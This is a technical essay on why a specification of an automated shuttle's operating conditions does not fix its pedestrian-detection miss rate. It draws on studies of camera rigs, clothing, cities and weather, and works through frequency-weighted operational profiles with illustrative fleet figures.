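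The two versions of BEVFormer were affected least. They use a fixed grid of positions on the ground around the car, and look up the matching part of each camera's image from the camera's known position. Embacher and colleagues suspect that this makes the detector less dependent on where the cameras are. PETR and StreamPETR have no such grid, and adjust their estimates of where objects are in steps learned from one camera set-up. The effect of a property missing from the list therefore also depends on the detector, and a list that is good enough for BEVFormer might not be good enough for PETR.

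*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 14 camera arrangements, or rigs. The researchers, at Porsche and two German universities, replayed the same simulated traffic for every rig. Some rigs differed from a basic one in a single respect, such as having cameras with a 90° field of view instead of 65°. Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view changed in a way not covered in their training.

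Training on several rigs at once did not fix this in one experiment. Bader and colleagues trained a detector, BEVFusion, on a mixture of images from six rigs, with no more images in total than for a single rig. On three new rigs, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than when they trained it on the rig being tested.

The detectors averaged only 9 to 16 points out of 100 on the rigs they were trained on, so a detector for real use might lose less. Both experiments used a simulator and scored several kinds of object together, so the losses can't be converted into missed pedestrians per 1,000 encounters. But both kept the streets identical, which is hard to do on real roads.

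SAE International's definition can fairly be read to mean that an ODD belongs to one particular system and that the camera isn't part of the operating conditions. On that reading, a shuttle with lower cameras is a different system that needs its own tests. These experiments therefore don't show a change in miss rate for one unchanged shuttle, but they do show that two vehicles with identical specifications can drive through the same scenes and perform very differently. A developer can't apply one vehicle's miss rate to another just because their ODDs match.

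### The same crossing in different clothes

A pedestrian's clothes, in contrast, are outside the vehicle, and a shuttle's operator can't choose what people wear. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three cars from 2023 on a track at night for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The cars had automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian if the driver doesn't. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin moved across it.

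Kidd and Spivey varied the street lighting between 0, 10 and 20 lux, where 20 lux is the level that American federal guidance recommends for crossings. They also dressed the mannequin in four ways. The Mazda CX-5 reduced its speed by these average amounts with its headlights on low beam:

| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
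| Black, with a reflective running jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black, with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the mannequin in white clothing, the figure averaged 34% and hardly changed with the lighting. At 20 lux, the car braked hard for a mannequin in black but didn't brake for the same mannequin with reflective strips. The Honda CR-V didn't brake in any trial with the strips or the reflective jacket, although it did brake for either black or white clothing when the street lights were on. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in every trial but one.

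Within each column of the table, only the clothing changed, while speed, crossing, lighting level and headlight setting stayed the same. If an ODD specification listed all of these attributes except clothing, the 84% and 0% results would fall under the same set of conditions.

The strips also show why such a list is hard to complete. They help human drivers recognise a moving person when placed on joints and limbs, so an engineer who did think of clothing might have classed them as "easy to see". Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a whole human form, but they don't know the reason. They also warn that standard test mannequins could encourage carmakers to design for a narrow range of appearances.

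Kidd and Spivey's test measured whole braking systems, two of which also use radar, so a failure to brake doesn't prove that the camera's detector missed the mannequin. They ran at most three trials for each combination of conditions on each side of the road and didn't test for statistical significance. The cars had driver assistance, not an automated driving system. Their result has some support from a 2025 test of high-visibility clothing at night by the American motoring association AAA. The effects in that test ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* in the AASHTO Journal.

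Detection can also depend on who the pedestrian is. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on images of different groups of people and reported a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. Children are smaller, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from size. If the shuttle's route passes a school, it will encounter more children than the test included, but the traffic agents row in its specification will still say "pedestrians". The average difference in miss rate between people with dark and light skin was 0.15% by day and 3.16% at night, so a developer who tested only in daylight would probably have missed it.

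### From one city to another

A specification may also name the place of use, but the name of a city doesn't describe what its streets look like. Researchers have known since at least 2020 that this can be a problem. That year, in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on data from one country and tested it in the other. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) lists it among the early studies of how location affects detectors that use laser scanners. Embacher and colleagues point out that in such comparisons between datasets, the sensors change along with the surroundings, so nobody can tell which of the two caused a loss in performance.

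Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, avoided most of this by using a single dataset, nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. They tested a StreamPETR detector in Boston. It scored 16.45 mAP when trained on both cities and 10.18, or 38% less, when trained only on Singapore.

The training sets also differed in size. The full set had 28,130 samples and the Singapore part only 12,435, and a detector usually gets worse with less data. Qian and colleagues also didn't match the weather, light or type of road between the cities. Their comparison shows that a developer can't count on a detector trained in one city to work as well in another, but it can't show how much of the loss would remain if every listed attribute were equal.

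Another of their experiments comes closer to this. They generated artificial images from the road layouts and object positions of the Singapore recordings, used them for extra training and tested the detector in Boston again. The detector scored 13.06 when these images had the visual style of Boston and 11.24 when they had the style of Singapore. The layouts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from appearance, such as buildings, plants and light. The difference is small, and "style" here can include weather and time of day, which an ODD specification would list. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that unlisted appearance matters, and the clothing test is better evidence.

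### How much light and weather predict

This doesn't make the usual attributes a poor choice. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another collection, ACDC. At night, scores fell by up to 62.90% from their clear-daylight level. Averaged over the four conditions, the weakest detector, DETR, kept about 69% of its clear-weather score.

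Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in environment, but they also changed the dataset. The clear images all came from BDD100K and the difficult ones from ACDC, so different streets and cameras may have caused part of the fall. They could have checked this with clear daytime images from ACDC. The differences between fog, rain, snow and night are more reliable because all four sets of images came from ACDC, though some of the object counts are small. For example, the night images contain only 22 trucks, but these determine a quarter of the night score because it weights cars, buses, trucks and people equally.

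Real-world crash data show a similar pattern. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which emergency braking for pedestrians reduced the rate of crashes with them by 27% overall, but not on unlit roads at night. In their own test, lighting affected braking even when the mannequin's clothing stayed the same. With a mannequin in black and no street lighting, the Mazda reduced its speed by 30% on low beam and 68% on high beam, and the Honda by 0% and 40%. The difference between day and night can also change as the technology improves. The cars in AAA's tests avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, so the miss rate for a night cell is specific to a generation of systems.

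In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) looked for the factors that best predict whether a detector will miss a pedestrian in nuScenes. They collected dozens of facts about each scene, including the rain, wind and cloud cover from the nearest weather station. They compared these facts with the results of three camera-based and three laser-based detectors, using two statistical measures of dependence. They also trained a separate model to predict the misses and worked out which facts most influenced its predictions.

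For the camera-based detectors, the best predictors of a miss were the pedestrian's distance, their apparent size, and how much of them was hidden. Weather, time and the district where the recording was made correlated only weakly with misses. If this were true in general, an ODD specification made up of road types, rain and light would consist mainly of attributes that matter little for misses, and would omit the three that matter most.

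There are several reasons not to go that far. nuScenes contains both night and rain, and the detectors had presumably been trained on such images, while those of Mahin and colleagues had been trained only on images from clear days. A correlation over a whole dataset also depends on how common a condition is. In fleet A, the miss rate is about eleven times as high on wet nights as in the other cells taken together, but wet nights are only 3% of encounters, so they would barely affect an overall correlation. Kuznietsov and colleagues also counted a pedestrian as detected only if the detector placed the pedestrian within 2 m of the true position. Two of their three camera-based detectors had to estimate distance from a single image, which is difficult when the person is far away. Some of the distant pedestrians counted as missed may have been in the list of detected objects, but in the wrong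 place.

Size and occlusion are still important. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes an automated search for groups of images on which a pedestrian detector does badly, using categories similar to those in an ODD. It warns that small size in the image, often caused by distance or occlusion, can dominate the search so much that it finds no other weakness. For the shuttle, two minor roads with the same speed limit, rain and light can therefore have quite different miss rates if one has vans parked along both sides.

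The developer can respond to these findings by adding attributes to the specification, which may well be worthwhile for glare or parked vans. For example, splitting fleet B's wet-night cell by glare turns one cell with a miss rate of 20 into two with miss rates of 60 and 10. At 20% glare, their weights are 0.03 and 0.12. Each new cell is more uniform than the old one, so its miss rate should carry over better to another route. But the developer now needs two weights instead of one, and weather services don't record how often a pedestrian meets a shuttle in the glare of an oncoming car. If the developer also adds clothing, occlusion and apparent size with four values each, there will be 64 times as many cells, and each will need a weight and enough test encounters to measure a miss rate.

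## Adding frequencies to the attributes

Adding a weight to every cell turns an ODD specification into an operational profile. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) regard an ODD as an operational profile without a defined distribution.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, gives a small example of what goes wrong without weights. A program sorts photographs into dogs and cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany an accuracy of 90%. Two experienced testers check the promise with 1,000 photographs each:

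| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The last row assumes three dogs for every four cats, roughly the ratio in Germany. The second tester would reject a program that performs as promised. Either tester could have calculated 90.7% from their own photographs by finding separate rates for dogs and cats and weighting them 3 to 4.

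However, that is a ratio of animals, and the program receives photographs. If people photographed each cat twice as often as each dog, the ratio would be 3 to 8 and the accuracy 92.3%. So one has to decide what the weights are shares of before estimating them.

### What to count

The shuttle's weights are shares of pedestrian encounters, but an operator's records are more likely to show hours of driving. Here are 100 hours of service for fleet A (illustrative figures):

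| Cell | Hours | Encounters per hour | Encounters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 56 | 50 | 2,800 | 0.70 |
| Wet road, day | 20 | 30 | 600 | 0.15 |
| Dry road, night | 16 | 30 | 480 | 0.12 |
| Wet road, night | 8 | 15 | 120 | 0.03 |
| All cells | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 1.00 |

Fleet A spends 8% of its hours on wet roads at night but has only 3% of its encounters there, because fewer people are out walking. Weighting each cell's miss rate by its share of hours would give 3.56 misses per 1,000 encounters instead of 2.35. Shares of hours are suitable weights for a claim about misses per hour, as long as each cell's miss rate is also per hour. For this fleet, the result would be 9.4 misses per 100 hours, which is equivalent to 2.35 per 1,000 encounters.

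Zhao and colleagues point out that the unit also determines which statistical model fits. Encounters or trips can be modeled as a series of separate trials, each with some probability of failure, and miles or hours as a rate of failures over continuous driving. The usual versions of both models assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Single camera images break this assumption, since a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one image looks almost the same in the next. Encounters come closer to meeting it, but they aren't always independent either, for example when 20 people leave a station together on a wet night.

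The weights also apply only to particular vehicles and months. A council that wants to know about December needs December's weights, because an annual average would understate the wet nights. One way to define the group is by use case, such as "late runs from the station". *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation of an Automated Driving System* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) already arranges operating conditions by use case, and proposes four general strategies for ensuring that a vehicle doesn't leave its ODD. A developer who follows this structure already has a population to count over for each use case.

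For a fleet already in service, the estimate can be a simple count. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide the possible inputs of a car's control software into bins and count how often each bin occurs. If bin $i$ has occurred $o_i$ times so far and a new batch of data adds $u_i$ occurrences, its updated weight is

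$$p_i' = \frac{o_i + u_i}{\sum_j (o_j + u_j)}$$

A single vehicle would fill the many bins slowly, so Haensel and colleagues pool counts from the whole fleet. A Dirichlet distribution can represent how uncertain the resulting weights are.

Pooling is less helpful when the fleet moves. Haensel and colleagues expect a profile to need updating when the vehicles start work in a new city, since until then it reflects only the old one. Pooling makes this update slow. Suppose the operator of fleet A has counted 100,000 encounters, then starts a service in fleet B's town and adds 10,000 more there (illustrative figures). The pooled share of wet nights rises from 3% to 4.1%, but the share in the new town is 15%. The pooled weights give 2.64 misses per 1,000, which is correct for all encounters so far but less than half the rate in the new town. The operator should keep separate counts for each town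 and combine them only for claims about the whole fleet.

### How finely to divide

With two attributes, the developer can write down the cells by hand. For larger ODDs, Wiesbrock derives them from an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and their relations. The shuttle's ontology might contain a road with a surface, a light condition and a number of pedestrians, each with a distance and a kind of clothing. Two situations belong to the same cell if they match on everything in the ontology. Measurements such as distance are divided into ranges first, for example "near" for anything under 10 m. The cells then form a partition, meaning every situation in the ODD falls into exactly one of them.

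Wiesbrock calls an ontology with a probability for each of its cells a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. It is an operational profile whose cells come from an ontology.

Any cell can be divided further. A cat may be spotted, striped or plain, and a pedestrian may carry an open or closed umbrella. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same across all samples from a cell. Any single input is either a hit or a miss, so the rule must mean that no recognisable group within the cell has a different failure rate from the rest. The shuttle's wet-night cell fails this test because inputs with headlight glare have a different failure rate from the others.

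If a partition satisfied the rule, a developer would need only new weights for a new town. But Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can expect to find such a partition systematically with realistic resources. He recommends making the model as fine as possible, because any approximation of the real population is better than none.

The advice "as fine as possible" is doubtful if the weights have to be estimated from counts. Fleet A has 120 encounters on wet nights in 100 hours of service. Dividing them among the 64 combinations of clothing, occlusion and apparent size from the earlier example leaves an average of about two encounters per combination, too few to estimate a weight.

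The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* suggests a more practical procedure: start with a coarse definition that covers the whole environment, then refine each element to see whether the extra detail makes a difference to the vehicle. For the shuttle, the developer would measure 60 misses per 1,000 with glare and 10 without, and so split the cell. If kerbstone colour made no difference in the tests, the developer would leave it out. The drawback is that the cells then depend on one detector's test results, and the next version of the detector may need different cells.

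### Why separate totals are not enough

Published statistics mostly cover one attribute at a time. A weather service knows how often it rains, and an operator knows how much of its timetable falls after sunset. These figures are marginal probabilities. In fleet A, 18% of encounters happen on wet roads and 15% at night.

These two figures don't determine the share of wet nights. If that share is $w$, then wet days make up $0.18 - w$ of the encounters, dry nights $0.15 - w$, and dry days the remaining $0.67 + w$. With the miss rates of the four cells, the number of misses per 1,000 encounters is

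$$1\,(0.67 + w) + 3\,(0.18 - w) + 5\,(0.15 - w) + 20\,w = 1.96 + 13\,w$$

No share can be negative, and there can't be more wet-night encounters than night encounters, so $w$ can be anything from 0 to 0.15. This puts the miss rate between 1.96 and 3.91 in 1,000.

Both ends of this range are possible. An operator who keeps the shuttles in the depot on wet nights has a $w$ of 0. Another might run evening shuttles only when it rains, for people who would otherwise walk, so all of that operator's night encounters would be on wet roads and $w$ would be 0.15. The two could have the same totals for rain and darkness, but the second would miss twice as many pedestrians.

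An operator can estimate the share of encounters on wet nights by multiplying the wet share by the night share, but can't know whether the estimate is accurate without counting the wet nights. The calculation assumes that the two attributes are independent. For fleet A, it gives a wet-night share of 2.7%, close to the actual 3%, and 2.31 misses per 1,000. For fleet B, where 30% of encounters are on wet roads, 50% are at night and 15% are both, the estimate is exact.

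For two attributes with $n$ and $m$ values, the marginals leave $(n-1)(m-1)$ numbers in the joint distribution undetermined. That is one number for rain and darkness, and 24 for Wiesbrock's example with seven times of day and five temperature classes. For the specification with 20 attributes of four values each, 60 numbers describe all the marginals, but the full distribution needs about $10^{12}$.

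### Completing the distribution

Engineers often describe a large joint distribution with a Bayesian network, a graph with an arrow from each attribute to those that depend on it. Each attribute has a table with its probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. Wiesbrock considers such tables unmanageable for a whole ODD, because adding or merging a value means changing many of them. In a PEON, the modeller enters only the marginals and a short description of each dependency, and algorithms compute the tables.

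The simplest dependencies are logical, such as "it never snows when it is warm". This rule can determine how often two conditions occur together. If it snows in 2% of all hours and never when it is warm, then it is cold and snowing in 2% of all hours.

Most dependencies between attributes are only tendencies. For example, temperature usually rises until about midday and then falls, and the modeller can describe this with a curve that gives a typical temperature for each time of day. Real temperatures scatter around the curve, so a distribution that followed it exactly would generally contradict the marginals from the weather records. The algorithm instead considers couplings, which are joint distributions that reproduce the given marginals, and picks the one that stays closest to the curve on average.

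This is an optimal transport problem, which Wiesbrock explains using bakeries that supply bread to shops. The output of each bakery and the demand of each shop are fixed, like the marginals. A complete delivery plan specifies how many loaves each bakery sends to each shop. Every such plan is a coupling, and the best one has the shortest total distance. For the weather, the times of day replace the bakeries, the temperatures replace the shops, and the distance is how far a temperature is from the curve.

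The tightest coupling is usually too tight, since some middays are cold. Wiesbrock therefore adds noise. He numbers the classes of both attributes in order and gives each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ a starting value

$$K_\beta(i,j) = e^{-\beta\,(i-j)^2}$$

which is largest where the numbers match. The algorithm then rescales the rows and columns of this table in turn until the marginals are right again. If $\beta$ is 0, all starting values are equal and the result is independence. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the tightest coupling.

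The shuttle is a good case for checking what this does. Number the dry road and the day 0, and the wet road and the night 1. Rescaling changes the four shares, but the product of the dry-day and wet-night shares, divided by the product of the other two, stays at $e^{2\beta}$. Together with fleet A's marginals, this determines every share (illustrative figures):

| $\beta$ | Wet-night share | Misses per 1,000 |
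|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 2.31 |
| 0.08 | 3.0% | 2.35 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 2.95 |
| 3 | 14.2% | 3.81 |

So the developer still has to supply the missing number, now as $\beta$. A modeller who only knows that "nights tend to be wetter" could defend any row of the table except the first. Wiesbrock suggests choosing $\beta$ to match the correlation in real data. With two values per attribute, however, measuring the correlation means counting the wet nights, which makes $\beta$ unnecessary. His method is more useful for large tables. For time of day and temperature, a curve and one noise setting can replace 24 numbers if the curve has the right shape.

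If two attributes have no link and no common cause in the model, the algorithm treats them as independent. Wiesbrock deliberately leaves season and time of day unlinked, which is correct for clock time but not for darkness, because the hours of darkness change with the season. A modeller may also omit a link by accident. For the operator who runs evening shuttles only in the rain, a model without a link between rain and darkness would predict 2.31 misses per 1,000 instead of 3.91.

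### The railway model

Wiesbrock develops his method for automatic trains, where the ODD is simpler because everything happens along a track. His model divides a railway line into three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Lines can be urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and each type has a probability (0.1 for urban and 0.4 for freight, for instance). A link marked "linear" makes long, gentle sections more likely on faster lines. Other branches add weather, signals, stations, woods and roads that cross the track. The model can then produce random scenes with a train, two cars and a few trees, in proportions set by the probabilities.

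This shows that one person can write and maintain a fairly large model, but many of the probabilities are placeholders, often with equal values for all classes, so it doesn't show that the proportions are right. The cars don't slow down as they approach the crossing, and Wiesbrock leaves pedestrian movements to the reader. For an urban shuttle, these would be among the most important parts of the model.

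He reports that an earlier research project used a rudimentary PEON to generate prototype test cases for a railway object detection system. He also cites experiments he ran with colleagues, in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than selecting combinations without frequencies. A thorough trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison to conventional testing, is still to come. Until then, developers have good reason to adopt the structure of a PEON, but the fact that a PEON produced a weight is not enough reason to trust it.

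The structure would already help with contracts. Wiesbrock proposes that customers use a PEON as a requirements document, so that a promise of 90% accuracy comes with a description of what the program will encounter and how often. Such a description would have prevented the disagreement between the dog and cat testers.

### Where the numbers come from

Each of the usual sources has its own bias. Weather stations, often at airports, record rainfall, but the shuttle's cells depend on whether the road is wet, and a road stays wet after the rain stops. Traffic counts tend to cover vehicles on main roads better than pedestrians on minor ones. Crash records overrepresent dangerous conditions because they leave out journeys without a crash. Recordings from test drives reflect the drivers' working hours. The shuttle's own logs come closest to what the developer needs, but if its detector is used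 to count pedestrians, the count omits those it misses. At 20 misses in 1,000 this hardly changes the weights, although it could matter for a much weaker detector. Most outside sources also include conditions in which the shuttle doesn't run, such as snow, so the developer has to remove these and rescale the remaining shares so that they sum to 1.

Carmakers already estimate frequencies when they apply ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate how often a vehicle is in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous, using exposure classes from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). By duration, E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. Engineers can also rate exposure by frequency, where E4 means the situation occurs on almost every drive and E2 means most drivers meet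 it a few times a year. They combine the class with ratings for severity and controllability to decide how rigorously they have to develop a function.

That purpose needs only orders of magnitude, and the classes are too coarse to serve as weights. If one applied the percentages to encounters, fleet A's wet nights would be in E3 and its other three cells in E4, although one of those three accounts for 12% of encounters and another for 70%. Someone who knew only the four classes could narrow fleet A's miss rate to between about 1.8 and 5.9 in 1,000. This range is narrower than the 1 to 20 that follows from the ODD alone, but wider than the range from the two marginals. A cell's class also depends on how finely one divides the conditions. Splitting wet nights by glare, clothing and parked vans could move every piece into E2 without making wet nights any rarer.

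### Testing every combination equally

A developer without weights might test each cell equally often. For the shuttle, this would give an average of 7.25 misses per 1,000 encounters, which is three times fleet A's rate and well above fleet B's. That average would be correct only for a fleet that met a quarter of its pedestrians in each cell, or whose mix happened to give the same result.

The equal test is still useful. Compare two tests of 4,000 encounters each, one with 1,000 encounters in every cell and one in fleet A's proportions. These are the misses to expect on average (illustrative figures):

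| Cell | Equal test | Fleet A's proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 1 | 2.8 |
| Wet road, day | 3 | 1.8 |
| Dry road, night | 5 | 2.4 |
| Wet road, night | 20 | 2.4 |
| Total | 29 | 9.4 |

The equal test gives the engineers three times as many misses to study and a much better estimate of the miss rate on wet nights. If they later obtain fleet A's weights, they can apply them to the miss rates from the equal test and get 2.35 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that tests chosen by category can support a reliability estimate if the calculation includes the distribution within and across the categories. Without that distribution, the remaining risk is unknown even when the tests cover every category.

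The raw totals can also mislead engineers about what to fix. In the equal test, dry days produce only 1 of 29 misses and look unimportant. In fleet A's service, they produce more misses than any other cell because they are so common. Halving the miss rate on dry days would prevent 0.35 misses per 1,000 for fleet A, and halving it on wet nights would prevent 0.30. Fleet B's priorities are very different, because the same changes would prevent 0.18 and 1.50 misses per 1,000.

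Software engineers have long known about this problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could find and repair many such faults without making the system noticeably more reliable. Zhao and colleagues also warn that nobody has proved that testing by category finds more faults, and that random tests drawn from the operational profile may do better under conditions that aren't especially unusual.

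However, a representative test isn't enough on its own, because a system can perform well on average and still perform badly for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss at most 1 person in 100 million on the tracks. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the system roughly meets its target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often. He concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately. To test one group, the developer fixes the attribute that defines it in the PEON and uses the probabilities of all other attributes given that value, so the test still has a realistic mix of weather and light.

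A test case drawn from a PEON starts as a cell, such as "wet road, night, one pedestrian, near". Wiesbrock makes it concrete by picking a value uniformly at random from each range, so a "fast" train with a range of 50 to 150 km/h might get a speed of 87 km/h. This is harmless if the cells are as uniform as his rule requires, but for coarse cells it adds another unmeasured distribution. If the shuttle's developer drew rainfall this way from the whole permitted range of 0 to 7.6 mm/h, two thirds of the test cases would have more than 2.5 mm/h of rain, although in most towns drizzle is far more common than rain that heavy.

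## Getting from attributes to images

The operator of fleet A now has a weight for each of the four cells but still lacks $\Pr(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images within each cell. Nobody can write that distribution down in full, but estimating a miss rate doesn't require it. If the developer has a random sample of encounters from a cell, the share of misses in the sample estimates $m_c$. The sample also contains glare, dark coats and parked vans in roughly the same proportions as in real service, even if nobody thought of them.

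### Sampling within the cells

This is why Abrecht and colleagues want developers to plan their recordings from the ODD and leave the details to real scenes. It works only if the recordings within each cell are random with respect to those details. Suppose the shuttle's developer sends a recording vehicle through fleet A's town for ten hours in each cell (illustrative figures):

| Cell | Encounters recorded | Share of recordings | Weight in service |
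|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 500 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wet road, day | 300 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Dry road, night | 300 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Wet road, night | 150 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The developer planned equal hours but got unequal numbers of encounters, so the campaign has its own unplanned operational profile. Over all the recordings, the detector would miss an average of 4.72 pedestrians in 1,000, about twice the 2.35 in fleet A's service. As with the equal test, the developer can correct this by applying the service weights.

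The developer cannot make this correction within a cell. If the crew did all its wet-night recording on a one-way street, with glare in 2% of encounters instead of 20%, the miss rate for wet nights would be about 11 in 1,000 instead of 20. The developer could not reweight for glare because nobody noted it. Similarly, if a technician cleaned the lens before every recording drive, none of the four cells would have images taken through a dirty lens. The developer can reduce such biases by drawing the recording runs at random from the operator's timetable and treating the vehicle as the operator would. This still assumes that next year's service will resemble the timetable.

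Random recording also tends to miss rare cases. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of wheelchair users, who appear less often in recordings because they are less common than people on foot. If 1 encounter in 2,000 involves a wheelchair user (another illustrative figure), there is a better than even chance that the 1,250 encounters in the table include none. The developer can record wheelchair users on purpose, but must then give them their own cell and weight, or they will count for too much. In training, it can be sensible to give severe cases extra weight, which Abrecht and colleagues call an "adjusted exposure". A test set with the same adjustment gives the wrong miss rate unless the developer reverses the adjustment.

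The number of images in a sample says little about how much evidence it contains. Pai calculates how many test images the airfield sign detector would need for its measured error rate to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, except with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.012$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives 26,393 images. The formula requires independent samples, but successive images from a camera are not independent. A camera that takes 10 images a second would record 26,393 in 44 minutes, and in that time on a dry day the shuttle meets only about 37 pedestrians.

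The same problem affects the rule for confirming a sign. Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of images and the software to confirm a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the images were independent, about 5 signs in 100,000 would go unconfirmed, below the permitted 20. If the network detected each sign in either all 12 images or none, for instance because some signs are faded, the figure would be 10,000 in 100,000. Real sequences are somewhere in between. Pai assumes independence only to derive the requirements and calls for engineers to verify them on real, dependent sequences. This verification is necessary because a network could meet the requirement per image and still fail the one per sign.

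Dependence can also make a test too easy. If the developer shuffles all the recorded images and puts every fifth one in the test set, almost every pedestrian in the test set will also be in the training set, a fraction of a second earlier or later. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage. It can also happen when both sets come from the same few streets. In Cityscapes, a collection of street images, each city belongs to only one of the sets. The shuttle's developer could likewise keep each day and each street within one set. Hiding the test set from the engineers also helps, although they still learn a little about it each time they use its results to choose between models.

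A developer can simulate wet nights instead of waiting for them. A simulator can produce 1,000 wet-night encounters with glare in exactly 20% of them, a mix that a recording crew couldn't guarantee. But the renderer determines how headlights spread across wet asphalt. If it made the glare too faint, so that the detector missed 15 pedestrians in 1,000 with glare instead of 60, the rate for the cell would again be 11 instead of 20 (illustrative figures). Abrecht and colleagues treat unrepresentative synthetic images as a case of domain mismatch, a difference between the development data and what the network receives in use. They warn that test data with such a mismatch can't be used to estimate performance in the field accurately. Simulation is better suited to comparisons, such as the one between high and low cameras on the same virtual streets. Before taking a miss rate from a simulator,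 the developer should at least rebuild some recorded encounters in it and check whether the detector misses the same pedestrians.

### Describing the data as well as the street

A sample supplies the details without describing them, so a regulator has to go through the recordings to find out what it covers. Aviation engineers have tried to write more of this down. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, "when relevant, distributions of occurrences over particular time intervals". This definition allows for frequencies, which the basic definitions of ISO 34503 do not, but "when relevant" leaves the engineer to decide whether to specify them.

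Some of their parameters are also closer to the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors. Others cover the health of the system, such as whether it must cope with gradual deterioration or a failed sensor. They also give each layer of a system its own ODD, from the whole product down to the trained model. The shuttle's ODD would still contain rain of up to 7.6 mm/h, and the detector's ODD would contain the range of blur and contrast that such rain produces in its images. Somebody would have to measure that range, and measure it again after a change of camera.

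Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that a model may receive into categories. Their example is a model for aircraft take-off whose ODD has two parameters, speed from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitude from 0 to 15,000 feet:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data from the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
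| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | Inside only because of an error in the data | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Such an ODD closely follows the available data, as its lower altitude limit shows. The component that contains the model has to work down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but too few take-offs were recorded below sea level to train on, so the model's own ODD has a lower limit of 0 feet.

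The last category matters most for the shuttle. A muddy lens at noon on a dry road would be a novelty, because the conditions satisfy every row of the shuttle's specification but the mud still blocks the detector's view. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelties in operation. If the system could measure the missing property, the engineers would have included it in the specification. The health parameters that Kaakai and colleagues propose would at least prompt someone to consider the lens.

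The scheme suits a model with two inputs better than one with millions. Describing an image by its brightness, contrast and blur reduces it to three numbers, and two images can match on all three even if only one shows a pedestrian. Kaakai and colleagues report no experiment either. They rely on the agreement of two aviation committees that are preparing a standard, and in 2025 Pai, a co-author, still described the committees' work as unpublished.

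In his own paper of that year, Pai is more precise about the distribution that a performance requirement presupposes. A limit on a model's error rate refers to the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. With $y$ for the correct answer, the failure probability is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x,y} \Pr(y)\,\Pr(x \mid y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model's answer differs from $y$ and 0 otherwise. Pai wants engineers to characterise both the overall distribution of inputs, which reflects the operating environment, and the distribution of inputs for each correct answer, which reflects what the function is for. The shuttle's miss rate depends only on the second of these, with "pedestrian" as the correct answer. Hours of film of empty streets contribute nothing to it, though they would be essential for a claim about false alarms.

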